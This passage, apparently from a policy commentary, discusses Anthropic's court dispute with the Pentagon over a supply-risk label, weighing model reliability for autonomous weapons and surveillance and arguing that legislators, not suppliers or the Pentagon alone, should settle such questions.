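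The judges who doubted Anthropic's case unintentionally gave this reply some support. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant that Claude might not do what the government wanted, which is a reason for the Pentagon to distrust a supplier. The same concern is also a reason not to let such a model choose whom to kill.

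The argument from reliability is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic would still worry about a model that tracked millions of Americans without error, because the company thinks the law is out of date. Thayer's objection is stronger here, since updating the law is the legislature's job. But allowing "all lawful uses" also leaves much of the decision to the Pentagon, which writes its own policy on autonomous weapons. Congress could settle both questions for every supplier by passing a law.

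The argument that models are too unreliable for use in weapons no longer applies if they become reliable enough, and the Pentagon and Anthropic may disagree about when that happens. The Pentagon tests each new version of a model before using it, while Anthropic relied on its own training and testing. The supplier often knows best how its model fails and should have to disclose this, including to the commanders who will use the model. People who answer to voters and courts should decide whether one wrong target in a thousand is acceptable, but a company that finds the rate too high should still be free not to sell.
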